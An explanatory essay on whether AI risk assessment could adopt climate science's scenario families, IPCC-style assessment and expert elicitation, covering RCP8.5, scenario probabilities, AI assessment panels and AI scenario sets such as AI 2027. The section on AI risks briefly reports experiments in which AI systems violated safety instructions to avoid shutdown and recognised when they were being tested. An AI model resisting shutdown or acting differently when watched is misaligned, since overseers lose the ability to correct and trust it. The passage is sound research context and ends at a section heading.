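# Could AI risk assessment use the scenario and expert-elicitation methods of climate science?

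## The proposal and its background

The climate of 2100 depends on decisions people have not yet made and on physical processes researchers only partly understand, so climate scientists cannot predict it. To assess it, they write sets of scenarios, run many computer models on each, question experts under formal protocols where the models fall short, and report the results in terms with fixed meanings. Since 2023, some researchers, officials and company leaders have proposed a similar approach to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), usually citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for governments.

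### From emissions to impacts

A climate assessment follows a chain of causes. Burning coal, oil and gas and clearing forests emit carbon dioxide, part of which builds up in the air and warms the planet's surface. Warming changes rainfall, heat and sea level. The resulting harm depends on where people live and how well they have prepared.

A rough calculation shows how the result of one step in the chain is used in the next. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), in which Australia's national science agency summarises the latest international accounts, projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2026. Over the past decade land and ocean have absorbed 49% of what people emitted, so about 22 billion tonnes should stay in the air. It takes roughly 7.8 billion tonnes to raise the concentration by one part per million, which gives a rise of 2.8 parts per million. The published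 projection for 2026 is a rise of 2.2 parts per million, to 427.7, presumably in large part because the amount that forests and oceans absorb varies from year to year.

For the next link, Allan, Arias and colleagues estimate in the *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the surface by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. If emissions stay at the 2026 level for 24 years, they will total about 1,040 billion tonnes and add about 0.47°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.28°C to 0.65°C. Extreme daily rainfall intensifies by about 7% for each degree of warming, so the heaviest downpours would become about 3% heavier. Estimating how many houses would flood as a result requires further models of rivers, drains and cities, each of which adds its own error.

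The calculation began with an assumption, which is the first of three sources of uncertainty. Hawkins and Sutton (2009) distinguished these sources in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions*, and climate scientists still use their division.

Future warming depends partly on what people do. According to the IPCC's 2021 report, the surface in 2081–2100 is very likely to be 1.0°C to 1.8°C warmer than in 1850–1900 under the very low emissions scenario, and 3.3°C to 5.7°C warmer under the very high one. The IPCC treats what people will do as a matter of choice and does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

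The climate system's response is another source of uncertainty. It accounts for most of the width of each range, since both ends assume the same emissions. Scientists often express the response as climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Allan and colleagues put it at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. More research can narrow this uncertainty, as it has since the IPCC's previous report, which gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

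Natural variability makes climate projections uncertain even when emissions and the climate's response to them are both known. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, attribute this uncertainty to the chaotic evolution of the climate system. They call it irreducible once information about the starting state has been lost, which takes a few years at most for the atmosphere. Natural variability can also hide the effects of large changes in emissions for a while. The pandemic cut fossil emissions by 5.7% in 2020, and climate scientists could not detect any effect on global temperature. Even the difference in temperature trends between the lowest and highest emissions scenarios takes up to about 20 years to show.

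Separating the three shows which remedy each calls for. Governments can act on emissions, researchers can study the climate's response, and nobody can do much about variability except plan for it.

### What the IPCC does

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments. Hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors, thousands of others review the drafts, and three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts and the options for cutting emissions. The fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024) describes the reports as relevant to policy without prescribing it. Authors may set out what different responses would do, but they do not tell governments which to choose.

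The IPCC assesses published climate research and does not produce climate projections itself. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the organisation runs no models, takes no measurements and conducts no research of its own, and its authors cited more than 66,000 sources in the Sixth Assessment Report. Independent groups build the climate models, and the World Climate Research Programme coordinates the project in which those groups run the same experiments. The IPCC's authors judge how strong the evidence for a finding is and how far the literature agrees. They express these judgements in calibrated language, which uses words such as "likely" with fixed definitions.

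At the end of the IPCC's assessment process, government delegates approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, consider this the IPCC's main institutional innovation. Because delegates must agree to every sentence, it is hard for a government to disown the findings later, but the process also slows the work and brings political negotiation into a scientific text.

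### Probability and deep uncertainty

The word "probability" has two meanings in these assessments. The first is long-run frequency, which can be counted from records. For example, a ten-year heat extreme is a temperature that the daily maximum exceeded on average once a decade in 1850–1900. The second is degree of belief. Climate sensitivity has a single value for the Earth, so there is no frequency to count. When assessors say it is "likely" to lie between 2.5°C and 4°C, they are stating how strongly they believe this, given the evidence they have.

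Degrees of belief have to be consistent with each other, so someone who gives an event a 70% probability must give a 30% probability to its not happening. Observers can also check them against outcomes, since about seven in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 70% should happen. But this check requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century is a degree of belief about an event with no precedent, and a single outcome would be little evidence of whether that probability had been reasonable.

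Researchers speak of deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on which model describes the system, on the probabilities, or on how good or bad the outcomes would be. A roulette wheel is uncertain but not deeply so, because everyone accepts the same model and odds. The collapse of an ice sheet comes much closer to deep uncertainty. The IPCC includes it among outcomes that it "cannot rule out", says that the impacts could be very large, and keeps it in the assessment without a precise probability. Much of AI risk looks like this, and for some of it experts also disagree about whether the hazard exists at all.

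### The risks at issue and the estimates that exist

Three kinds of AI risk recur in the assessments. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, such as by committing fraud, launching cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot reliably stop or correct them. Wider social harm, which can occur without misuse or loss of control, includes lost jobs, a decline in trustworthy information, and the concentration of wealth and power in the few firms and countries that build AI.

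The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers all three and cites different kinds of evidence for each. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so there are cases to study. For loss of control, the panel relies largely on experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and on the growing ability of leading systems to recognise when someone is testing them. Assessing how far such laboratory behaviour predicts a disaster outside the laboratory depends on theory and judgement.

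Current estimates of these risks take several forms. Individual researchers and executives state their own probabilities, often for a loosely defined event such as "catastrophe", with no date. Surveys collect such numbers from hundreds or thousands of people and report a median, which can hide a very wide spread. Risk modellers break a harm into steps, say from a novice's plan to make a pathogen to its release, and put a number on each. AI companies rate their own models, sometimes with a word such as "low" and sometimes against internal thresholds. The UN panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their thresholds. Scenario reports describe one or more futures in detail, with or without probabilities.

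These estimates are hard to compare, and the climate chain helps to explain why. A single figure, such as a 10% risk of catastrophe, combines a guess about what companies and governments will do with a guess about how the technology will behave. Two people may both say 10% when one expects dangerous systems under strict regulation and the other expects fairly safe systems under no regulation. A climate scientist's probability of 3°C of warming by 2100 would be hard to use for the same reason if it didn't specify emissions.

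### How the proposal arose

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, October 2023) called for an International Panel on AI Safety. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, published the proposal. Its signatories included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The signatories wanted a body that would build consensus about the most important risks by circulating validated research. A further Carnegie paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (August 2024), discussed how to organise such work.

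By then a first assessment was under way. In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in Britain had commissioned an international scientific report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, the work of 96 experts, came out in early 2025. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and others, 2026), drew on more than 100. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. But the writers had full discretion over the content, and no government approves the text line by line.

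Soon afterwards, on 26 August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly established a standing body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by consensus. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with no more than two of any nationality. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel is to report every year, far more often than the IPCC does, on existing research into the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, but it has no power to regulate. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) announced the first comprehensive one for 2027.

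People often describe the panel as an IPCC for AI. Both bodies assess research done by others, and neither recommends policy. However, the IPCC's members are governments, whereas the AI panel's members are individuals serving in a personal capacity, and its findings do not need United Nations approval. This makes the panel faster and more independent, but it lacks the commitment that governments make when their own delegates agree to the wording.

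Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, makes a different proposal from within the research community. He separates generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. By his account, many people do the first and the Bengio report does the second well, but nobody does the third. He wants NeurIPS, the leading annual conference in AI research, to take it on, because it can bring the field together (more than 16,000 people attended in 2024) and because scientists trust it more than they trust government summits. He would adopt three IPCC practices: open nominations, repeated discussion in place of voting, and calibrated terms for questions on which participants can't agree. One objection is that AI companies fund the conference and employ many of those who attend. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing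 papers can contain the problem. That seems optimistic, because a company's researchers could hardly step aside from every question that affects the company in the way a reviewer steps aside from a single paper.

The UN panel, which was created after Bommasani wrote, does part of the work he found had not been done, since its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement. However, its preliminary report represents a broad consensus of 40 people, which falls short of agreement across the field.

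### Institution and method

Most of this debate is about who sits on the panel, who appoints them, how they vote and how often they publish. For example, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written at Oxford while diplomats were still negotiating the resolution, recommends a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 experts, four working groups and two-thirds majorities for amending the annual report. It also touches on method, suggesting that one group agree on a definition of risk and that the experts include all credible positions. Neither suggestion is a method for arriving at a probability, or for deciding what to do when two credible positions imply very different ones.

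Setting up a panel does not by itself answer this question. The preliminary report's executive summary warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability range. The IPCC can state a likely range for warming because modelling groups had already run common scenarios through dozens of models and compared the results with more than a century of measurements. A panel on AI with the same rules, membership and review process would still need comparable studies to assess, so the missing range is not a fault in how the panel was set up.

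Research groups could agree on a common set of AI scenarios, put experts through a formal elicitation protocol or compare several risk models on one question without any treaty or resolution. The "evidence dilemma" described by the UN panel gives them a reason not to wait: governments need evidence before they act, but if they wait until it is clear, they may act too late. Climate scientists use scenarios and expert judgement to assess the parts of the future they cannot yet measure.

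## How climate science builds families of scenarios

Researchers have published thousands of climate scenarios, each an internally consistent account of how emissions and land use could develop. The most detailed climate models take too much computing time to run on more than a few of them, and modelling centres can compare their results only if they all use the same ones. So every six or seven years climate scientists agree on a small family of scenarios within the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh round. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design of the current family, which has seven members.

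### From storyline to impact study

Researchers start with a storyline about how societies might develop. In one storyline behind the 2026 scenarios, nationalism revives, countries raise trade barriers, and climate policies collapse because governments give them low priority. Researchers then attach numbers to the storyline, including population and income. These numbers can change a good deal between rounds. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that the "middle of the road" storyline now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than in its original version.

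A formula that energy researchers call the Kaya identity shows how such numbers lead to emissions:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

Suppose that by 2100 the population grows by 20% and income per person triples, while the energy needed for each dollar of income falls by 60% and the carbon dioxide from each unit of energy falls by 30%. Emissions are then multiplied by 1.2 × 3 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 1, so they barely change. If the carbon dioxide from each unit of energy stayed the same, emissions would rise by 44%.

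Scenario builders calculate energy use and its carbon content with integrated assessment models, large computer models that combine economics, engineering and environmental science. Many search for the cheapest mix of technologies that meets demand. To get lower emissions from the same storyline, modellers add a climate policy, usually a price on carbon.

These models have drawn a lot of criticism. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, reviews much of it. Even experts find it hard to see why a model's scenarios rely on one technology rather than another. The models represent new technology better than changes in how people live, and their scenarios rarely include futures without economic growth. Policymakers mostly see the futures that this small group of models can produce, so they tend to overlook the possibilities the models leave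 out.

The best-known example is carbon removal. Models that minimise cost and give less weight to distant costs tend to emit more now and remove carbon dioxide from the air later, with technologies that do not yet exist at scale. The 2026 family still relies on carbon removal. Hausfather calculates that one of its scenarios removes 2,360 billion tonnes by 2150, roughly 60 years of today's emissions. About 1,750 billion tonnes of that would go underground, more than the 1,460 billion that a recent study estimated as a prudent limit on storage.

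More than one level of emissions can fit the same storyline, so several teams run each scenario and the organisers choose one result, the "marker", for the climate models. The data release *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026) lists seven teams, from the United States, Europe, Japan and Brazil, which together produced around 90 candidates for the seven markers. The organisers also adjusted the emissions so that every scenario starts from the same observed figures for 2023.

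Climate models then turn emissions into temperature, rainfall and other variables. In earlier rounds, the organisers supplied the carbon dioxide concentration for each year. This time most models will calculate it themselves, so the results will include the uncertainty about how much carbon land and ocean absorb. Finally, impact researchers correct known biases in the climate models' output, refine the coarse maps to a local scale, and combine them with data on people and land use to estimate, for example, how many houses will flood.

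Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the teams to leave climate damage out of the emissions scenarios. If a scenario already included lost harvests, an impact study based on it would count them twice. The drawback is that the scenarios with the most warming describe economies that the warming does not harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider these scenarios plausible only if one assumes no climate impacts.

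### From four scenarios to a grid

The IPCC produced the first families itself. An expert group wrote four scenarios for its 1990 report, mainly for climate modellers to use. Six more followed in 1992, the first global scenarios to cover the full range of greenhouse gases. For the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), published in 2000, a team of 50 authors assembled 40 scenarios and picked six as markers. They arranged their storylines along two axes: whether the world becomes more global or more regional, and whether it puts the economy or the environment first. At the IPCC's request, neither the 1992 nor the SRES scenarios included new climate policies.

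In 2006 the IPCC asked the research community to develop new scenarios, and the modellers founded a consortium to coordinate the work. Each SRES scenario had combined social development with an amount of warming, and the modellers wanted to separate the two. They first selected four emissions pathways from the literature, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance due to human activity. RCP2.6 has the lowest forcing and RCP8.5 the highest.

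Meanwhile, other researchers wrote five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which describe how the world might develop without climate change or climate policy. Their themes are sustainability (SSP1), the middle of the road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5).

The two sets form a grid, with the five social pathways along one side and seven levels of forcing along the other. Each cell is a scenario in which the world develops along one pathway and adopts whatever climate policy it needs to reach one forcing level. SSP5-8.5, for instance, combines fossil-fuelled development with a forcing of 8.5. *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research* describes the grid as a toolkit that researchers can use to tailor scenarios to their own questions. Some cells are empty. For example, modellers found no way to reach the lowest forcing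 in the divided world of SSP3.

The grid works because carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere. A tonne emitted in India warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Canada, so climate modellers need only the total. Soot, sulphur and changes in land use have local effects, but these differ so much from model to model that no consistent regional pattern has emerged. Researchers can therefore combine one climate run with many social scenarios. A researcher studying deaths from heat can combine the climate at a forcing of 4.5 with the wealthy, cooperative society of SSP1, and then with the poorer, divided one of SSP3. The climate is the same in both cases, so the difference in deaths comes from social conditions.

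The move from SRES to the RCPs and SSPs also changed the order of work. Under SRES, climate modellers had to wait for the emissions scenarios, and impact researchers had to wait for the climate modellers' results. Once researchers had agreed on the forcing levels, climate modellers could run the RCPs while other groups were still writing the SSPs.

The next round was still slow despite this parallel process. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that getting from the integrated assessment models' emissions to the final climate runs took from 2015 to 2020. By then the first years of the projections had already passed, and the pandemic had interrupted a path that the scenarios showed as smooth. Impact studies started later still, so the IPCC's working group on impacts could make only limited use of the new scenarios.

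For the current round, the organisers extended the observed data to 2023 and had the storylines diverge only from 2026. Even so, nearly three years passed between the first planning meeting in June 2023 and the first climate runs in spring 2026. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect impact researchers to be short of time before the next IPCC report. AI scenarios produced on that schedule would be out of date before anyone used them.

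### The seven scenarios of 2026

The new scenarios are named after their emissions paths. None of them assumes a world without climate policy, although earlier families used such a world as a baseline. Hausfather estimated the warming in each new scenario by running 841 versions of a simple climate model, all consistent with past warming and the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity. The full climate models may give somewhat different results.

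| Scenario | Main assumption | Net CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, °C (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then net zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then net zero CO₂ by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
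| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming overshoots 1.5°C, then large removals bring it down | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Warming overshoots 1.5°C by as little as is plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

Every scenario has to be plausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues define this as having a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", but give no numerical threshold. They call a scenario implausible when its likelihood is too low to matter for the project's purposes, and they accept that this judgement is subjective. A plausible scenario should reach its outcome by a causal path that fits what scientists know about nature and society. Scenarios with strong climate policy should also be feasible, so the teams considered how fast countries could cut emissions or build up carbon removal.

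The High scenario should be "as high as plausible". If climate policy largely fails, it is meant to show which tipping points the planet might reach, what extreme weather would look like, and where known ways of adapting would stop working. A scenario in the middle of the range could not show this. The designers assumed that governments retreat from climate policy, interest in fossil fuels revives, and the cost of renewable energy stops falling rapidly. The world would then burn considerably more fossil fuel than companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology, though less than geologists estimate to exist.

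Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for the seven scenarios, because doing so would require methods and subjective judgements on which researchers in the field do not widely agree. They expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between, since both are near the limits of what is plausible. They also warn against treating the Medium scenario as the most likely, and accept that the future could fall outside the range of the scenarios.

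The emissions curves published in April 2026 were stylised placeholders for model results still to come. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, compared them with the final versions in July. Cumulative carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up to 2100 had fallen from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes in the High scenario and from 3,098 to 2,528 billion in the Medium scenario. (Hausfather's totals in the table are higher because they include land use.) These cuts of about a fifth came from replacing drawn curves with model output, not from new information about the world. The phrase "as high as plausible" evidently leaves modellers wide discretion over the numbers.

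### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The top of the range has come down much further since the previous round. When Hausfather ran the highest scenarios from the IPCC's last three assessment cycles through the same simple model, they led to 4.6°C to 4.9°C of warming in 2100. The new High scenario leads to 3.3°C. The history of RCP8.5, the best known of those earlier scenarios, shows how people use scenarios that come without probabilities.

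RCP8.5 was published in 2011 to represent the high end of the scenarios without climate policy, at roughly the 90th percentile of those in the literature. That ranking does not mean it had a 10% chance of coming true, because published scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures. RCP8.5 assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100, which seemed less odd at the time than it does now. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that global emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries.

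Some researchers then described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", suggesting that the world would end up there without further action. Van Vuuren, who helped to develop the scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that this was incorrect and that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". The label was misleading even for a world without climate policy, because many other no-policy scenarios in the literature had lower emissions.

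In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi called the return to coal in RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters warned in 2020 against presenting the scenario as business as usual, as did Roger Pielke Jr. and Ritchie in 2021. Other researchers defended the scenario. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reported that historical emissions had matched the scenario's total to within 1%, and that it was also the best match for projected emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies.

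The match with past emissions was weak evidence about the future. A cumulative total changes slowly, so it can stay close to a scenario for years after annual emissions have diverged from it. This is roughly what happened with RCP8.5. Annual emissions followed it until the early 2010s, then flattened, and have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues declared the emissions of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather estimates that real progress, such as climate policy and cheaper solar power, explains about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C difference in warming between SSP5-8.5 and the path implied by current policies. The rest of the difference arises because SSP5-8.5 was never particularly likely, as its critics had argued.

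Pielke writes that the new round also found SSP3-7.0, another high scenario, implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues name only SSP5-8.5 as implausible, but SSP3-7.0 has about a third more cumulative emissions than a scenario they designed to be as high as plausible, so Pielke's inference is fair.

RCP8.5 had become a political target before its retirement. In May 2025 a White House executive order listed its use by federal agencies as an example of misleading science. Many climate scientists shared the order's complaint that people had presented the scenario as a likely outcome. President Trump had much less basis for his post of 16 May 2026, which announced that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC replied that it did not own the scenarios. Retiring RCP8.5 also does not show that a prediction was wrong, because the scenario was not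 a prediction. *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (Yandell, 2026) describes the change as a regularly scheduled revision that partly reflects the move away from fossil fuels.

In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed removing most references to the highest scenarios from the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a report that underlies much of the US government's climate planning. Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, called this a serious mistake. One argument for keeping studies of very high warming is that a lower emissions path could produce similar temperatures if warming releases more carbon from soils and permafrost than models expect, or if the climate is more sensitive than the central estimate. Hausfather calculates that the new High scenario has about a 20% chance of reaching 5°C of warming by 2150.

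In *Fool Us Once* (2026), Pielke, a critic of RCP8.5, accuses Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of using the new scenarios to bring RCP8.5 back into the debate, and objects to their calling the new projections "forecasts". PBL, the Dutch environmental agency where Van Vuuren works, saw little need to rush a change in either direction. Its *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026) says that both the upper and the lower bounds of the Netherlands' national climate scenarios remain possible.

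### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

Climate scientists argued about this kind of misuse long before RCP8.5 existed. The SRES deliberately gave no likelihoods for its scenarios. In *Nature* in 2001, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is as well as how large it could be. If the experts did not estimate the odds, he argued, users would make their own estimates, with less knowledge and often without saying so.

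Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the SRES authors, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists derive probabilities from repeated measurements, and that nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to collect them. Each future also depends on a long sequence of earlier choices. Population, income and technology influence one another, so an analyst cannot assign probabilities to each separately and multiply them.

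The argument from repetition is too broad, because it would also rule out the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity. Interdependence makes probabilities hard to estimate, but not meaningless. A stronger reason to treat human choices differently is that people can respond to a forecast, while climate sensitivity stays the same whatever the IPCC publishes. If experts announced that high emissions were very unlikely, governments might relax their policies and make high emissions more likely.

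Schneider's prediction about users has held up well. Researchers were advised to use all six of the 1992 scenarios, but they often took a single high one, IS92a, as their baseline. Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" repeated the pattern on a larger scale, because the label implies a high probability without stating one. Official probabilities might not have prevented this. Experts asked in 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in coal, might have given RCP8.5 a good chance, and their estimate could have stayed in use after those conditions changed.

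Researchers have since estimated probabilities for emissions in several ways. Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery (2021) fitted a statistical model to countries' past income and carbon intensity and projected the trends. Frances Moore and colleagues (2022) simulated how public opinion, policy and the cost of technology affect one another. Kevin Rennert and colleagues (2022) relied partly on a survey of experts. Van Vuuren and colleagues called such studies valuable but did not adopt their results, and they left the likelihood of the new scenarios to further research.

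Their own method still involves some judgements of probability. To exclude SSP5-8.5, they had to judge its likelihood negligible, and they ranked scenarios at the edges of the range as less likely than those in the middle. They made these judgements in words, which makes them harder to misuse as forecasts but also harder to check.

In practice, climate scientists' probabilities still depend on the scenario. Hausfather estimates the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 at about 25% in the Medium scenario and about 60% in the High one. Anyone who wants a single figure has to weight the scenarios by how likely they think each one is. Considering only these two scenarios, someone who thinks Medium is nine times as likely as High gets 28.5% (0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 60%), while someone who thinks they are equally likely gets 42.5%. These two people agree about the physics and disagree only about what governments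 will do. A city planner who trusts neither set of weights can still look for a flood defence that works acceptably in both scenarios.

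## Scenario sets for AI

Officials who want to test an AI policy against several futures can already choose between sets of scenarios. The OECD, the UK Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, have each published a set, and none of the three attaches probabilities to its scenarios. Another group wrote a single detailed story instead and meant it as a prediction.

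### How three institutions built their sets

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 also uses. Under "Progress Stalls", the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Under "Progress Slows", they handle well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. Under "Progress Continues", they carry out month-long professional projects on a computer, and under "Progress Accelerates", they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work.

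Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and scored each scenario on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. By 2030, the problem-solving score is still 2 in Progress Stalls but reaches 3, 4 and 5 in the three faster scenarios. Eight variants cover uneven progress. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems become creative and good at checking their own reasoning but still cannot learn on the job.

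The most concrete numbers come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures how long a software task would take a human expert, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds in half of its attempts. Hobbs and colleagues started from a length of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. The doubling time stays at seven months in Progress Continues, and each doubling comes 10% faster than the last in Progress Accelerates.

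By mid-2030 this gives 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and more than a month. A day here means 24 working hours, so 24 days is 576 hours, or about 14 ordinary working weeks. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% is fairly arbitrary. With 30% instead, Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027, and with 3%, in 2034.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, has five scenarios on three paths for AI capabilities. Two scenarios follow the slow path. In Slow Burn, few people adopt AI and security measures contain most harms, while in Open Frontier, many people adopt it and security measures are less effective. Two more follow the middle path. Labour markets adapt in Augmented Growth, but in Transformation Economy, AI displaces workers on a large scale and most of the profits go abroad. The fast path has only Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive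 tasks and competing developers neglect safety.

GO-Science built its scenarios using morphological analysis, in which analysts choose the factors that matter most, give each a few possible values, list every combination and remove those that make no sense. For its first set, in 2023, GO-Science used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It checked every pair of outcomes for consistency, which left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In 2026 GO-Science kept the method and added a sixth uncertainty by separating job losses from adoption.

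The Centre for Future Generations applied the same method on a larger scale. It drew on the SSPs, the social storylines of climate research, which also begin with a list of underlying drivers. Its staff listed 25 factors, cut them to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

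One of CFG's rules excluded an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI has not automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not see enough at stake. This removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the list. Another rule excluded worlds without a treaty in which one developer is a year ahead of all its rivals while the United States leads China by less than a year. That rule covered 64 combinations, 16 of which had already been removed, so 336 remained. After further cuts, CFG's staff grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised the stories with a panel of 20 experts.

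CFG and GO-Science both excluded some scenarios for reasons other than plausibility. CFG left out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), GO-Science's first set, deliberately has no largely benign future. These choices make sense for testing policies, but they mean that the share of bad endings in these sets doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is.

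CFG's *The future of AI* (July 2025) has five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in whether AI research accelerates itself and whether one actor dominates. Progress stalls in Plateau, and a few companies control capable but imperfect agents in Big AI. The other three are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. CFG also estimated the computing power used in each year's largest training run. At first it grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold a year in Take-off, and growth slows over time in both.

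### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company that automates its own research. AI goes from writing all the company's code to superintelligence within a year, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, threw the draft away and started again.

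So much detail makes a story less likely to come true. Ten claims that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, have only an 11% chance of all being right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, accepts this trade-off and argues that a specific hypothesis is worth working out even when it is unlikely. Many readers also took the title *AI 2027* as a firm forecast. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year but put the chance of a later date above 50%, and they added a note explaining this in November 2025.

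Their forecast dates have since moved later and then earlier. Around the start of 2026, they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at about 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's figures with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

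The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

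The forecast went from 2027 to the 2030s and back in about 19 months. The move back rests mainly on one report about one company, and the authors say that they published quickly and may have made mistakes. Still, because they published dates and numbers, readers can see how wrong the earlier forecasts were. The OECD and GO-Science mostly describe the world in 2030, and nobody can score those descriptions before then.

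### What a climate family does that these sets do not

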